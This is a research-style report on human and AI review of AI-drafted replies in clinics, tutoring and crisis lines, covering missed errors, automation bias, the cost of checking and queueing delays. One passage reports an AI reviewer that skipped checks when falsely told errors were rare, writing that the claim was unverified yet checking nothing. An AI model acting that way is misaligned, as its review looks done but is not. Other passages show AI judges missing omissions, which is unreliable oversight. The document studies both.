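Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 physicians. Only five noticed the child's ketoacidosis. One physician caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply to a fictitious patient.

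Of the 20 physicians, 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error and at most nine left the draft unedited, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A service that counts every logged edit to a faulty draft as a correction will therefore overestimate its detection rate.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Reviewers' opinions of the drafts are evidently a poor guide to the errors they miss.

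If these detection rates held in a live inbox, review would remove only about a quarter to a third of the expected harm from such errors. But the test was small. Five catches out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 11% to 47%, and four errors can't represent everything that can go wrong in a patient message. The messages were also simulated, so the physicians didn't know the patients and their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts had a serious error, which is probably more than in a well-run service, and people tend to find a smaller share of errors when there are fewer of them.

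Medical Economics gives no figure for physicians who answered the same messages without a draft. Some of them might have missed the ketoacidosis too. The test shows that reviewers missed most of these errors, but not how many they missed because of the drafts.

### Omissions and false statements

The evidence that omissions are harder to catch than false statements is surprisingly weak for people and much stronger for language models.

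*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published detection rates for human reviewers. It reports that the physicians in the simulation caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The simulation had only four errors in total, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two rates.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians check model-written summaries of medical records and consultations against the originals. Working without help, the clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the important omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source didn't support. These rates are again very similar, although finding an omission and rewriting a sentence are different tasks.

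| Reviewers | What they were looking for | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians (Medical Economics; Fox and colleagues) | Errors in drafted patient messages | A quarter to a third |
| 3 clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | Omissions in medical summaries | 50.4% on average; 20% to 70% by clinician |
| 12 radiologists (cited by Fox and colleagues) | Missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone | 61.8% on average; 42% to 92% by radiologist |

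Fox and colleagues describe the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound. The clinicians, who also co-authored the study, had the source beside the summary, knew they were looking for omissions and spent more than 11 minutes on each review. Someone clearing an inbox has less time and is not usually looking for omissions. The figure also depends on what counts as important, which another model, GPT-5, determined. Only about 15% of the passages the clinicians highlighted as missing matched GPT-5's list, so their choices of what a summary should include differed considerably from GPT-5's.

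There is a tentative sign that Stanford's clinicians let missing warnings through more readily than wrong names, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the simulation. Outdated vaccination advice is a false statement, but it looks just like current advice. Whether a reviewer needs outside knowledge to spot an error may matter more than whether the error is a false statement or an omission.

Language models are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes from 112 medical consultations, with one note complete and the other having a single fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an AI judge then scored each note against the consultation transcript. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the faulty note lower than the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When a fact had been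 removed, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The task is harder still in a live service, where there is no correct version to compare with. Two of the judges had to look for missing information and give a yes-or-no verdict. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Fox and colleagues suspect that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check.

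These judges all came from one family of models and ran without step-by-step reasoning. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which used a little reasoning, did better but still flagged only about 20% of the notes with omissions, along with 2% of the complete ones. Since omissions caused most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*, a model reviewer could score well on a test of false statements and still miss the errors most likely to injure someone.

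### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers' usual explanations for why reviewers miss errors are older than language models. Studies of model-written text now support some of them, while others rest mainly on evidence from aviation or radiology, or on plausible reasoning.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, traces the idea to aviation, where psychologists argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. It cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews similar evidence from radiology, where readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions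 were wrong. Training doesn't seem to fully prevent this, since in another trial in the same review, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had been taught about AI's limitations.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of these cases, about a third, and kept it in the rest.

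People who trust a model more may check it less. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who regularly used chatbots for clinical documents. On average, they said they checked 70% of the texts line by line, and those who trusted the tools more reported checking a smaller share. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and people probably overstate how carefully they check. Nearly two-thirds of the staff had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

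Reviewers can also miss errors because their vigilance declines. Even a reviewer who is sceptical of the machine can lose concentration after 50 good drafts. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that people who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. The MedStar researchers suggested that their physicians had lost vigilance because most of the drafts were fine. However, they didn't compare sessions with few and many errors, so the evidence for this explanation comes from monitoring tasks rather than from reviews of drafted messages.

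Anchoring means that people's judgment shifts towards the first answer they see. For example, if a draft treats a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach virus, the physician may check whether the advice is right for a stomach virus rather than whether the child has one. In the Boston study of cancer messages, the drafts shaped what the oncologists sent, which offers some support for anchoring but doesn't prove that it made them miss errors.

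Fluent prose may hide errors because readers often treat clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking. A language model can write a wrong dose in a clear sentence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a set of interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some participants named persuasive wording as a possible source of bias. Interviews can show that doctors worry about this, but they can't measure how many errors it causes. Researchers could test the effect by planting the same error in a polished draft and a clumsy one and comparing how often reviewers catch it.

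Reviewers sometimes also miss errors because they lack the information needed to check the draft. Caddy's supervisors, for example, never hear the client. When the information exists but takes effort to find, people tend to rely on the machine, according to research on decision support summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Telling reviewers to concentrate will not help much if they have to open four screens to confirm one sentence.

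### When less checking makes sense

A reviewer who checks good drafts quickly is not necessarily being careless. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo sets out a simple model of how long checking is worthwhile. Suppose it takes an average of k minutes to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within t minutes is then

**d = 1 − e^(−t ÷ k)**

The first few minutes find the most, and each further minute finds less. Suppose also that an error costs r minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it and c minutes to sort out if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worth spending only while the share of drafts with an undiscovered error, p × (1 − d), is above

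**k ÷ (c − r)**

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, r is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes and will find 92% of the errors. If 1% do, the reviewer should spend less than a minute on each and will find 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of messages go out with an error. On this model, a better drafting system saves time but doesn't make messages safer until its error rate falls below the threshold, where checking is no longer worth the time.

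This reasoning depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. A reviewer who believes the drafts contain a tenth as many errors as they do will stop checking too early. The calculation also has to include the effects on everyone involved. A reviewer who counts only their own time will set c too low, because the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error.

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and collected no data on people. These were the experiments with nine-figure financial briefs, and the reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. In one experiment Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty briefs at each level:

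| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without a lookup, the reviewer caught no errors, however closely it read the brief. With one lookup, it caught about twice as many as it would have by checking a figure at random, so some errors must have looked suspicious. Across the levels with at least one lookup, it caught 89% of errors where one company's figure had been copied to another, leaving a visible duplicate. It caught 44% to 67% of each other kind of error, such as a figure from the wrong period.

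In another experiment the reviewer could choose how much to check. The reviewer was told to count a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes). When Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked either every figure or none in 96% of reviews. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the error rate was 2%, and checked everything in all of them when the rate was 10% or more.

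The reviewing model also checked far less when Lijo falsely told it that errors were rare. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the claimed error rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

These percentages are not estimates of human detection rates, because people get tired and their instructions don't usually state how much a missed error matters. The result for zero lookups is the most likely to apply to people, since a person who doesn't open the record can't reliably catch a wrong figure that only the record can show is wrong.

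### Ways to catch more errors

Putting the sources beside a draft, as Caddy does with its links, is an obvious way to make it easier to check. Chanda and colleagues' study shows both the benefit and the risk. Their system cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer before giving their final answer. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

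The sources helped physicians accept good advice. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians switched to the model's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. But apparent support also led physicians to accept bad advice. When the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, and in only eight of 23 if they thought a source supported it.

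Every physician saw the sources, so the study can't show whether links are better than no links. Its results suggest that a link can make a wrong answer more convincing when the source is on the right topic but doesn't fully support the claim. A service could reduce this risk by showing the exact passage next to the sentence it is meant to support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises similar findings from experiments on explanations, which reduced over-reliance when they made an answer easy to verify but could otherwise increase it.

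Another remedy is to have reviewers write or choose their own answer before they see the draft. Experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance on AI recommendations. But Chanda and colleagues' physicians had all answered first and still abandoned 17 of those 48 right answers. The order may also not matter much for overall performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from this year in which physicians did better than with conventional resources whether they saw the AI's opinion first or second.

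Before showing a draft reply, a hospital could ask the reviewer one question, such as whether the patient needs to be seen today. Having the reviewer write the whole reply first would defeat the purpose of the draft. The question would be aimed at errors like the missed ketoacidosis, although none of these trials tested it.

Software can also highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. Bedi and colleagues' system uses a second model to mark unsupported sentences in a summary and important sentences in the source that the summary may have left out. In their trial, three clinicians did 37 reviews with these flags and 38 without. Either the clinician or the software identified 79.0% of omissions in the reviews with flags, compared with 50.4% in those without, and the flagged reviews took no longer.

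That improvement overstates how much more the clinicians noticed, because an omission counted as identified if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could have been chance (p = 0.08). In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups. Clinicians were also no more likely to change an unsupported sentence when the software had flagged it (51%) than when it hadn't (58%). There is no sign that the flags reduced the number of errors left in the final text.

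False alarms may be part of the reason. The software flagged about 25 source sentences per review, and fewer than one in five was a true omission by the study's standard. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms may read the next flag less carefully.

A second model can also check the draft independently, before or after the human reviewer. Different models catch different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The study didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when a service combines several checkers.

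Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note, which worked better than asking whether anything was missing. One version identified 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single request, identified 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. These rates are in the same range as those of the physicians in the simulation, although the tasks were different.

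The results changed a lot on real notes from three commercial products. The two methods flagged 52% and 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission. They also flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no problem, though the audit may have missed omissions in some of these. A service would still have to recalibrate such a checker on its own messages and give it a suitable list of facts. For the woman with a fever during chemotherapy, a list taken only from her message would leave out the chemotherapy, so the checker would need her record too.

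Software that checks drafts can create a new kind of automation bias. People sometimes miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and a green tick beside a draft could easily have that effect. It may be safest to show reviewers specific possible errors but never tell them that the whole draft is fine. A trial would need to measure what reviewers miss when the software flags nothing, as well as what they catch when it flags a problem.

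Planted test errors could keep reviewers alert as well as measure their detection rate. If people check less when errors seem rare, occasional planted errors with prompt feedback might keep them looking. The closest evidence is from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which people supervised an AI coding agent. Participants caught 39% of hidden defects before they had seen the agent fail visibly and 40% afterwards. In tasks right after a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24. Any increase in alertness may have faded quickly, but the numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others. Seeing a visible failure is also different from being told what you missed, so for now planted errors are best used to measure detection.

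Finally, a service can limit how much each person reviews. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* summarises research on clinical decision support, where heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure made automation bias more likely. The newer evidence is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI advice in pathology and found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. People who were short of time did follow wrong advice more closely.

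Neither source tests a limit on the number of drafts per hour, and a sensible limit for messages about parking permits would be far too high for messages about chemotherapy. A service could set its own limit by planting errors in drafts at different points in a shift and at different workloads, then measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60% in the first hour and 35% in the fourth, the service should shorten the shift or give them fewer drafts, even if they say they feel fine.

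## What review costs in time

If a service limits how many drafts each person reviews, it has to hire more reviewers or let recipients wait longer. But review can save time, since checking a good draft may be quicker than writing a reply. Whether a service gains or loses time depends on whether it measures staff time or recipients' waiting time, and whether it compares review with writing replies by hand or with sending drafts unreviewed.

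Suppose a nurse takes three minutes to write a reply to a patient but one minute to check a draft. Drafts cut her working time per message by two-thirds, so she can answer 60 patients an hour instead of 20. But if she opens her inbox only at five o'clock, a patient who wrote at nine in the morning waits eight hours with or without drafts.

Whether review saves or adds time can also depend on what it is compared with. The nurse replies faster with drafts than without them, but a chatbot that answered the patient directly would take seconds.

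### Where the time goes

A recipient may have to wait for the model to generate a draft, for the draft to reach the front of a queue, and for a reviewer to read, check and edit it.

Without review, users wait only for the model to answer. GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public directly, takes an average of 10.7 seconds, according to the Government Digital Service. Users found this acceptable but were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Caddy takes four minutes, including a supervisor's check, which is about 22 times as long.

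The Government Digital Service is considering streaming, which would show users the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Streaming would require it to redesign some of its safety guardrails. Streaming is impossible with pre-send review, because the recipient would see the first sentence before the reviewer had seen the last.

Generating a draft took longer in the hospital pilots. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the study of physicians at UC San Diego Health, reports that on one day in January 2024 drafts appeared an average of 55 seconds after the patient's message arrived, and the slowest took 220 seconds. If a draft took more than four minutes, the software showed the physician the message without one. Delays of this length matter a lot in a live chat, though they matter little in an inbox.

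Reading and checking are hard to separate in a log. The San Diego study, like Stanford's pilot, measured "read time" from the physician's most recent click on the message, so the clock restarts if a physician leaves the message to look up a test result and then clicks on it again. The recorded time may therefore leave out some of the most careful checking.

### How queues build up

Queueing can take much longer than the review itself. Suppose one reviewer needs an average of two minutes per draft and can therefore clear 30 an hour. If drafts arrive at random and review times also vary randomly, a standard formula gives the average total wait in hours:

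**1 ÷ (drafts the reviewer can clear per hour − drafts arriving per hour)**

| Drafts arriving per hour | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Average total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

The total includes the two minutes of review, so the average draft spends four minutes in the queue at 20 arrivals an hour and 18 minutes at 27. The reviewer works at the same speed throughout, but the wait grows because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up after several drafts arrive together or one takes unusually long. At 30 arrivals an hour there is no spare time, and the queue tends to keep growing.

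Under the same assumptions, about one in 20 recipients waits at least three times the average, or an hour when 27 drafts arrive per hour.

More careful checking can also lengthen waits considerably. If the reviewer spends an extra 30 seconds on each draft, they can clear only 24 an hour. At 20 arrivals an hour, the average wait rises from six minutes to 15. Lijo's model of how long checking is worthwhile includes the reviewer's time but not the added wait for everyone further back in the queue. At 27 arrivals an hour, the more careful reviewer would never catch up. They would be under pressure to check less, which would shorten the queue but let more errors through.

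The formula assumes that review times vary a lot. If every draft took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be four minutes at 20 arrivals an hour and 11 minutes at 27. Real reviews probably fall between these two cases, but messages also tend to arrive in bursts, such as on Monday mornings, which makes queues longer.

Sharing a queue also reduces delay. Suppose two reviewers have separate queues, each receiving 27 drafts an hour. If they combine them into a single queue of 54 an hour, the average wait falls from 20 minutes to about 10.5, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. But reviewers are less likely to know the recipient when they share a queue, which matters more for a patient than for someone asking about a parking permit.

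### One tutor and several pupils

In a live chat, one reviewer can handle several conversations by switching between them while the recipients read and type. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* includes a small test of how many conversations a tutor can manage. The main trial couldn't measure this, because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and tutoring alone within the same hour. After the trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors did their usual job and six played pupils.

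The "pupils" started a new session every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or a pupil had seen no activity for more than a minute. The researchers then counted the open sessions, which averaged 2.3 for tutors working alone and 3.5 for tutors reviewing LearnLM's drafts.

Sessions took longer with LearnLM, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9. To estimate how many sessions a tutor could complete in an hour, the researchers combined the two measures:

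**sessions per hour = sessions at once × 60 ÷ minutes per session**

This gives 35.4 sessions an hour for a tutor alone (2.3 × 60 ÷ 3.9) and 41.2 for a tutor with LearnLM (3.5 × 60 ÷ 5.1), which is 16% more.

The researchers then divided the average pay of a British online tutor, £35.29 an hour, by these figures. A session with a tutor alone cost £0.997. With LearnLM, the tutor's time cost £0.857 and the model about £0.004, for a total of £0.861, which is 13.6% less than a tutor alone. Review is still much more expensive than letting LearnLM answer pupils directly, because nearly all of the £0.861 pays for the tutor.

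Tutors could serve more pupils, but each pupil's session lasted 31% longer. This may have been because LearnLM asked more questions, which could be good for learning, or because pupils waited longer for a tutor with more chats open. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

The estimated gain in throughput depends on a small difference in how many sessions tutors handled at once. If tutors with LearnLM had averaged 3.0 simultaneous sessions instead of 3.5, they would have completed about 35 an hour, the same as tutors working alone. With only six tutors in the role, a difference of half a session could easily be due to chance, and the paper gives no margin of error. In addition, the pupils were played by colleagues who knew they were taking part in a test.

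The simulation also measured the number of sessions at which tutors stopped coping, which is probably more than they could sustain through a lesson. With a new session every minute, many tutors must have reached that point within a few minutes, before most sessions had finished. The text attributes the session lengths to the simulation, but the caption of the results table attributes them to the main trial. If they came from the main trial, where tutors may have had fewer chats open, sessions at full capacity could take longer than the calculation assumes.

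Finally, the cost estimate assumes that there are always more pupils waiting. If only 20 pupils need help during an hour for which a school pays a tutor, the school spends the same with or without LearnLM. The researchers call the exercise an informal test, and it suggests only that supervised tutoring might be somewhat cheaper. They recommend a trial that assigns some tutors only to supervise and others only to tutor alone.

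### Timing replies to patients

Hospital inbox logs provide better evidence on working time. They usually show that drafts make writing slightly faster and reading slower, and save little or no time overall.

The San Diego study has the strongest design. Its 52 volunteers were primary care physicians, and the researchers randomly chose 25 of them to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments, who hadn't volunteered, served as an extra comparison group. The researchers analysed 10,679 replies. The figures below compare having access to drafts with not having it, whether or not the physician used them:

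- Read time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%).
- Reply time changed by −5.9% (−16.6% to +6.2%), which is compatible with no change.
- Replies became 17.9% longer (10.1% to 26.2%).

Before they had drafts, the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying. The estimates suggest that with drafts, a physician with those times would spend about six more seconds reading and four fewer replying. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% reduction in the time spent answering messages, and the results make a saving of that size unlikely.

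Physicians sent more text in about the same time. The extra sentences could help if they explain something useful or reassure a worried patient. But longer replies also take patients longer to read, and the study didn't measure whether patients preferred them.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, sent 919 replies between March and June 2024 and started from the AI draft in 58% of them. In more than half of those cases, they discarded nearly all of the draft, meaning that its word-overlap score with the final reply was below 10%.

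| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft and kept some of it | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Started from the draft but mostly discarded it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

(These are medians, so the reading and writing times don't add up to the totals.)

When clinicians kept some of the draft, they took longer to start writing but then wrote faster. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Their replies were also longer, typically 54 words instead of 34. Since clinicians mostly discarded more drafts than they found useful, starting from a draft probably saved no time overall.

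Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the groups may have contained different kinds of messages. A doctor who already knew the answer could have started typing without reading the draft, which would explain the short reading time for blank replies. The researchers also left out reading times above ten minutes and writing times above six because they thought these probably reflected interruptions. This was reasonable, but it may have removed some cases where a clinician spent a long time checking the record.

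In the New York study, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from a draft, about 7% less than the 355 seconds they took when they wrote from scratch. NYU Tandon adds that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saved time.

Staff started from about a fifth of the drafts they saw, so saving 24 seconds on each of those averages about five seconds per draft shown. Spending six seconds reading and rejecting each of the others would cancel that saving. The 355 seconds may already include time spent looking at the rejected draft, in which case the true time without any drafts could be lower. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* points out that drafts for messages that never got a reply also added to the reviewing work.

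The time a draft saves may depend on who uses it. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a year-long pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties. Using a draft saved an average of 13 seconds per message. Support staff saved 23 seconds but clinicians only 3, even though clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff did. Support staff may handle more routine questions, where drafts need less checking, or they may type more slowly.

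Clinicians view AI drafts more favourably than the measured times would suggest. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, but scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved. They suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing. Other studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* asked clinicians about time instead of measuring it. In one live deployment, 41% thought the tool could reduce their inbox time, and in another, more than 90% of nurses said it improved efficiency. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

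Making work less tiring is worthwhile even if the work takes just as long. But a hospital that plans to cut staff because its nurses say drafts save time should first check the logs to see whether they do.

Drafts from today's models would probably need less editing than those in these studies, but reviewers would still have to read and check them. In Groningen, when clinicians kept some of the draft, reading took more than a third as long as the whole task. A large time saving would require much shorter drafts or less checking. The San Diego and Groningen studies didn't measure missed errors. If a similar study found a large saving today, it would need to measure them to show whether reviewers had become more efficient or just less careful.

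### Does editing take longer than writing?

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write the replies themselves. The research behind this claim, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much a clinician would change by comparing the text of drafts with replies that clinicians had written, without timing anyone.

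They used a language model as a judge. It takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. If there is none, the clinician would have to add that sentence, and anything in the draft that matches nothing in the reply is something they would have to delete. Suppose the clinician wrote four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match. The draft then covers 50% of the reply (its recall), and 25% of the draft is usable (its precision). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

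**2 × 0.50 × 0.25 ÷ (0.50 + 0.25) = 0.33**

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this kind of score as the expected reduction in editing work, here 33%. In their tests on 100 partly synthetic patient messages, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26. A much smaller model they trained for the task scored 0.25.

The score probably overestimates how much doctors would change, because it counts harmless differences between clinicians as editing work. A reply written by another clinician scored only 0.24. Taken literally, this means that a doctor who received a competent colleague's reply as a draft would still have three-quarters of the work to do. Some doctors might edit that much, but many would send a good reply even if they would have written a different one.

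The score is also a poor guide to time because it gives additions and deletions equal weight. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the draft text was usable, so much of the predicted editing would be deleting unwanted sentences. Deleting a sentence takes a moment once the reviewer has decided to do it, whereas adding a missing question about symptoms takes thought and typing. But the score also leaves out the time needed to read the draft and check its facts.

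Seegmiller and colleagues explain that their hospital network had not allowed them to use their models on live messages. They trained and tested the models on past conversations, and some of the test replies came from clinicians paid to write them. Dartmouth, however, describes the work as a study of a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, gives the most specific figures about time. He says that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that editing 75% of a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. He guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when less than 30% of a draft needs editing. Dartmouth says that future work will measure how long doctors spend editing.

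The claim may still be right about bad drafts. In Groningen, clinicians who mostly discarded a draft took 171 seconds in total, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page. This fits the claim, but the difference is small and may have arisen because harder messages were more likely to get bad drafts. For drafts in general, the timing studies suggest that editing takes about as long as writing.

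### When waiting does harm

Waiting matters more for some messages than others. In the earlier invented example of a hospital inbox, review prevented £10 of expected harm per message by catching some of the drafts that failed to send a patient to hospital. Suppose each minute of waiting costs the patient 50p in worry or inconvenience. If review adds six minutes, the delay costs £3 and review is clearly worthwhile. If the queue grows and review adds 20 minutes, the delay costs £10 and cancels out the benefit, even though the reviewer catches just as many errors.

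A person who has just told a crisis counsellor that they plan to kill themselves may leave the chat if nobody replies, so the harm from waiting can increase suddenly. In Pham and colleagues' study of the Indian hotline, one counsellor preferred not to use the copilot in high-risk cases, saying, "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot". This counsellor had less than six months' experience and focused on one client at a time. Some survey respondents also raised concerns about delays from editing.

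In open-ended survey answers, 11 of 56 respondents said the copilot was most helpful with suicide or self-harm, while eight said it was least helpful there. A counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often had up to three clients at once, valued its suggestions for additional safety checks. A counsellor with three chats open may well get a draft sooner than they could write a reply.

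Most respondents (80.4%) agreed that the copilot improved their efficiency, but the researchers didn't time them. Drafts could plausibly speed up this work, and the peer-support service Koko reported that they halved its response time. Both figures come from comparisons with a person writing alone, so neither shows how much longer recipients waited than they would have for an unreviewed reply.

Waits of a few minutes add up even in less urgent conversations. A supervised session with LearnLM had about eight turns and took 5.1 minutes. If four of those turns were the tutor's and each waited six minutes for review, as in the queue with 20 arrivals an hour, the session would take at least 24 minutes. Many pupils would have given up or moved on to another question by then. In the simulation, the researchers treated one minute of inactivity as a sign that the tutor could no longer cope.

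Keeping waits that short means paying reviewers to be idle some of the time. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds per draft and can clear 180 an hour. Under the queue formula, the average total wait stays within 30 seconds only if the reviewer gets no more than 60 drafts an hour, which leaves them idle two-thirds of the time. An email service could send the same reviewer 170 drafts an hour if it accepted an average wait of six minutes.

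Another solution is to move human review to the end of the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients about their symptoms but must not diagnose them or recommend treatment. A second model checks each of its messages for individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the transcript, and either edits and approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient waits for human review once, instead of after every question.

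In a study with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, reviewing the system's work took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research. The size of the saving in a real clinic is uncertain, because the comparison is across separate studies and the simulated text consultations didn't resemble the physicians' normal practice.

The arrangement also removes some protection. No person checks the questions before the patient sees them, and the physician has to start a follow-up to ask about a symptom the model overlooked. If a patient describes crushing chest pain in the second message, someone needs to act before the interview ends and the note reaches a physician's queue.

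## Choosing which messages a person must check

A physician who reviews conversations only after they end still has to read every case. A service can save more time by having people check only some messages and sending the rest directly. It then has to decide which messages are worth checking and how to identify them before anyone has read the drafts.

### When a check is worth its cost

Review is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents, p × d × L, exceeds what it costs in the reviewer's time and the recipient's wait:

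**p × d × L > cost of the reviewer's time + cost of the delay**

Suppose one patient asks a clinic when it opens on Saturday, and another asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets.

| | Opening hours | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error (p) | 1% | 2% |
| Errors the reviewer catches (d) | 90% | 40% |
| Average loss from an error (L) | £5 | £2,000 |
| **Harm prevented (p × d × L)** | **4.5p** | **£16** |
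| Reviewer's time | 10p | £1 |
| Delay | 10p | £2 |
| **Cost of review** | **20p** | **£3** |

The clinic should send the reply about opening hours without a check. Checking it would be worthwhile only if more than 4.4% of such drafts were wrong, which could happen in a bank-holiday week if the website is out of date. The medication reply needs a check, and would still need one if the error rate fell to 0.4%.

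The rule compares reviewing a draft with sending it unreviewed, so it can mislead when reviewers are bad at finding errors. If the pharmacist caught only 5% of the medication errors, review would cost £3 and prevent £2 of harm, so under the rule the clinic would send the draft unreviewed. But each unreviewed message would carry £40 of expected harm, so the clinic should find a better check or have the pharmacist write the reply.

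Sending easy messages without review also shortens the wait for those that still need it. In the earlier queue of 27 drafts an hour, removing 15 easy ones would cut the average wait for the other 12 from 20 minutes to just over three.

A clinic can't always act on this calculation. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, requires a qualified person to review individual medical recommendations even when errors are rare.

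### What each way of choosing can miss

The simplest method is to choose by topic. Drawing on its work at the Department for Education, dxw suggests asking whether the documentation is extensive, covers a single subject and already answers the incoming questions. The assistant there could not handle questions that needed judgment or knowledge of local circumstances. dxw's tests were for deciding where an assistant is useful, but they would also be a sensible start for deciding which answers can skip review.

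Choosing messages for review by topic can fail when a message covers two topics. A patient might write, "What time do you open tomorrow? My chest has felt tight since lunch." A program that sorts messages by their main question could file this under opening hours. Sorting by the most serious thing the patient mentions would be safer.

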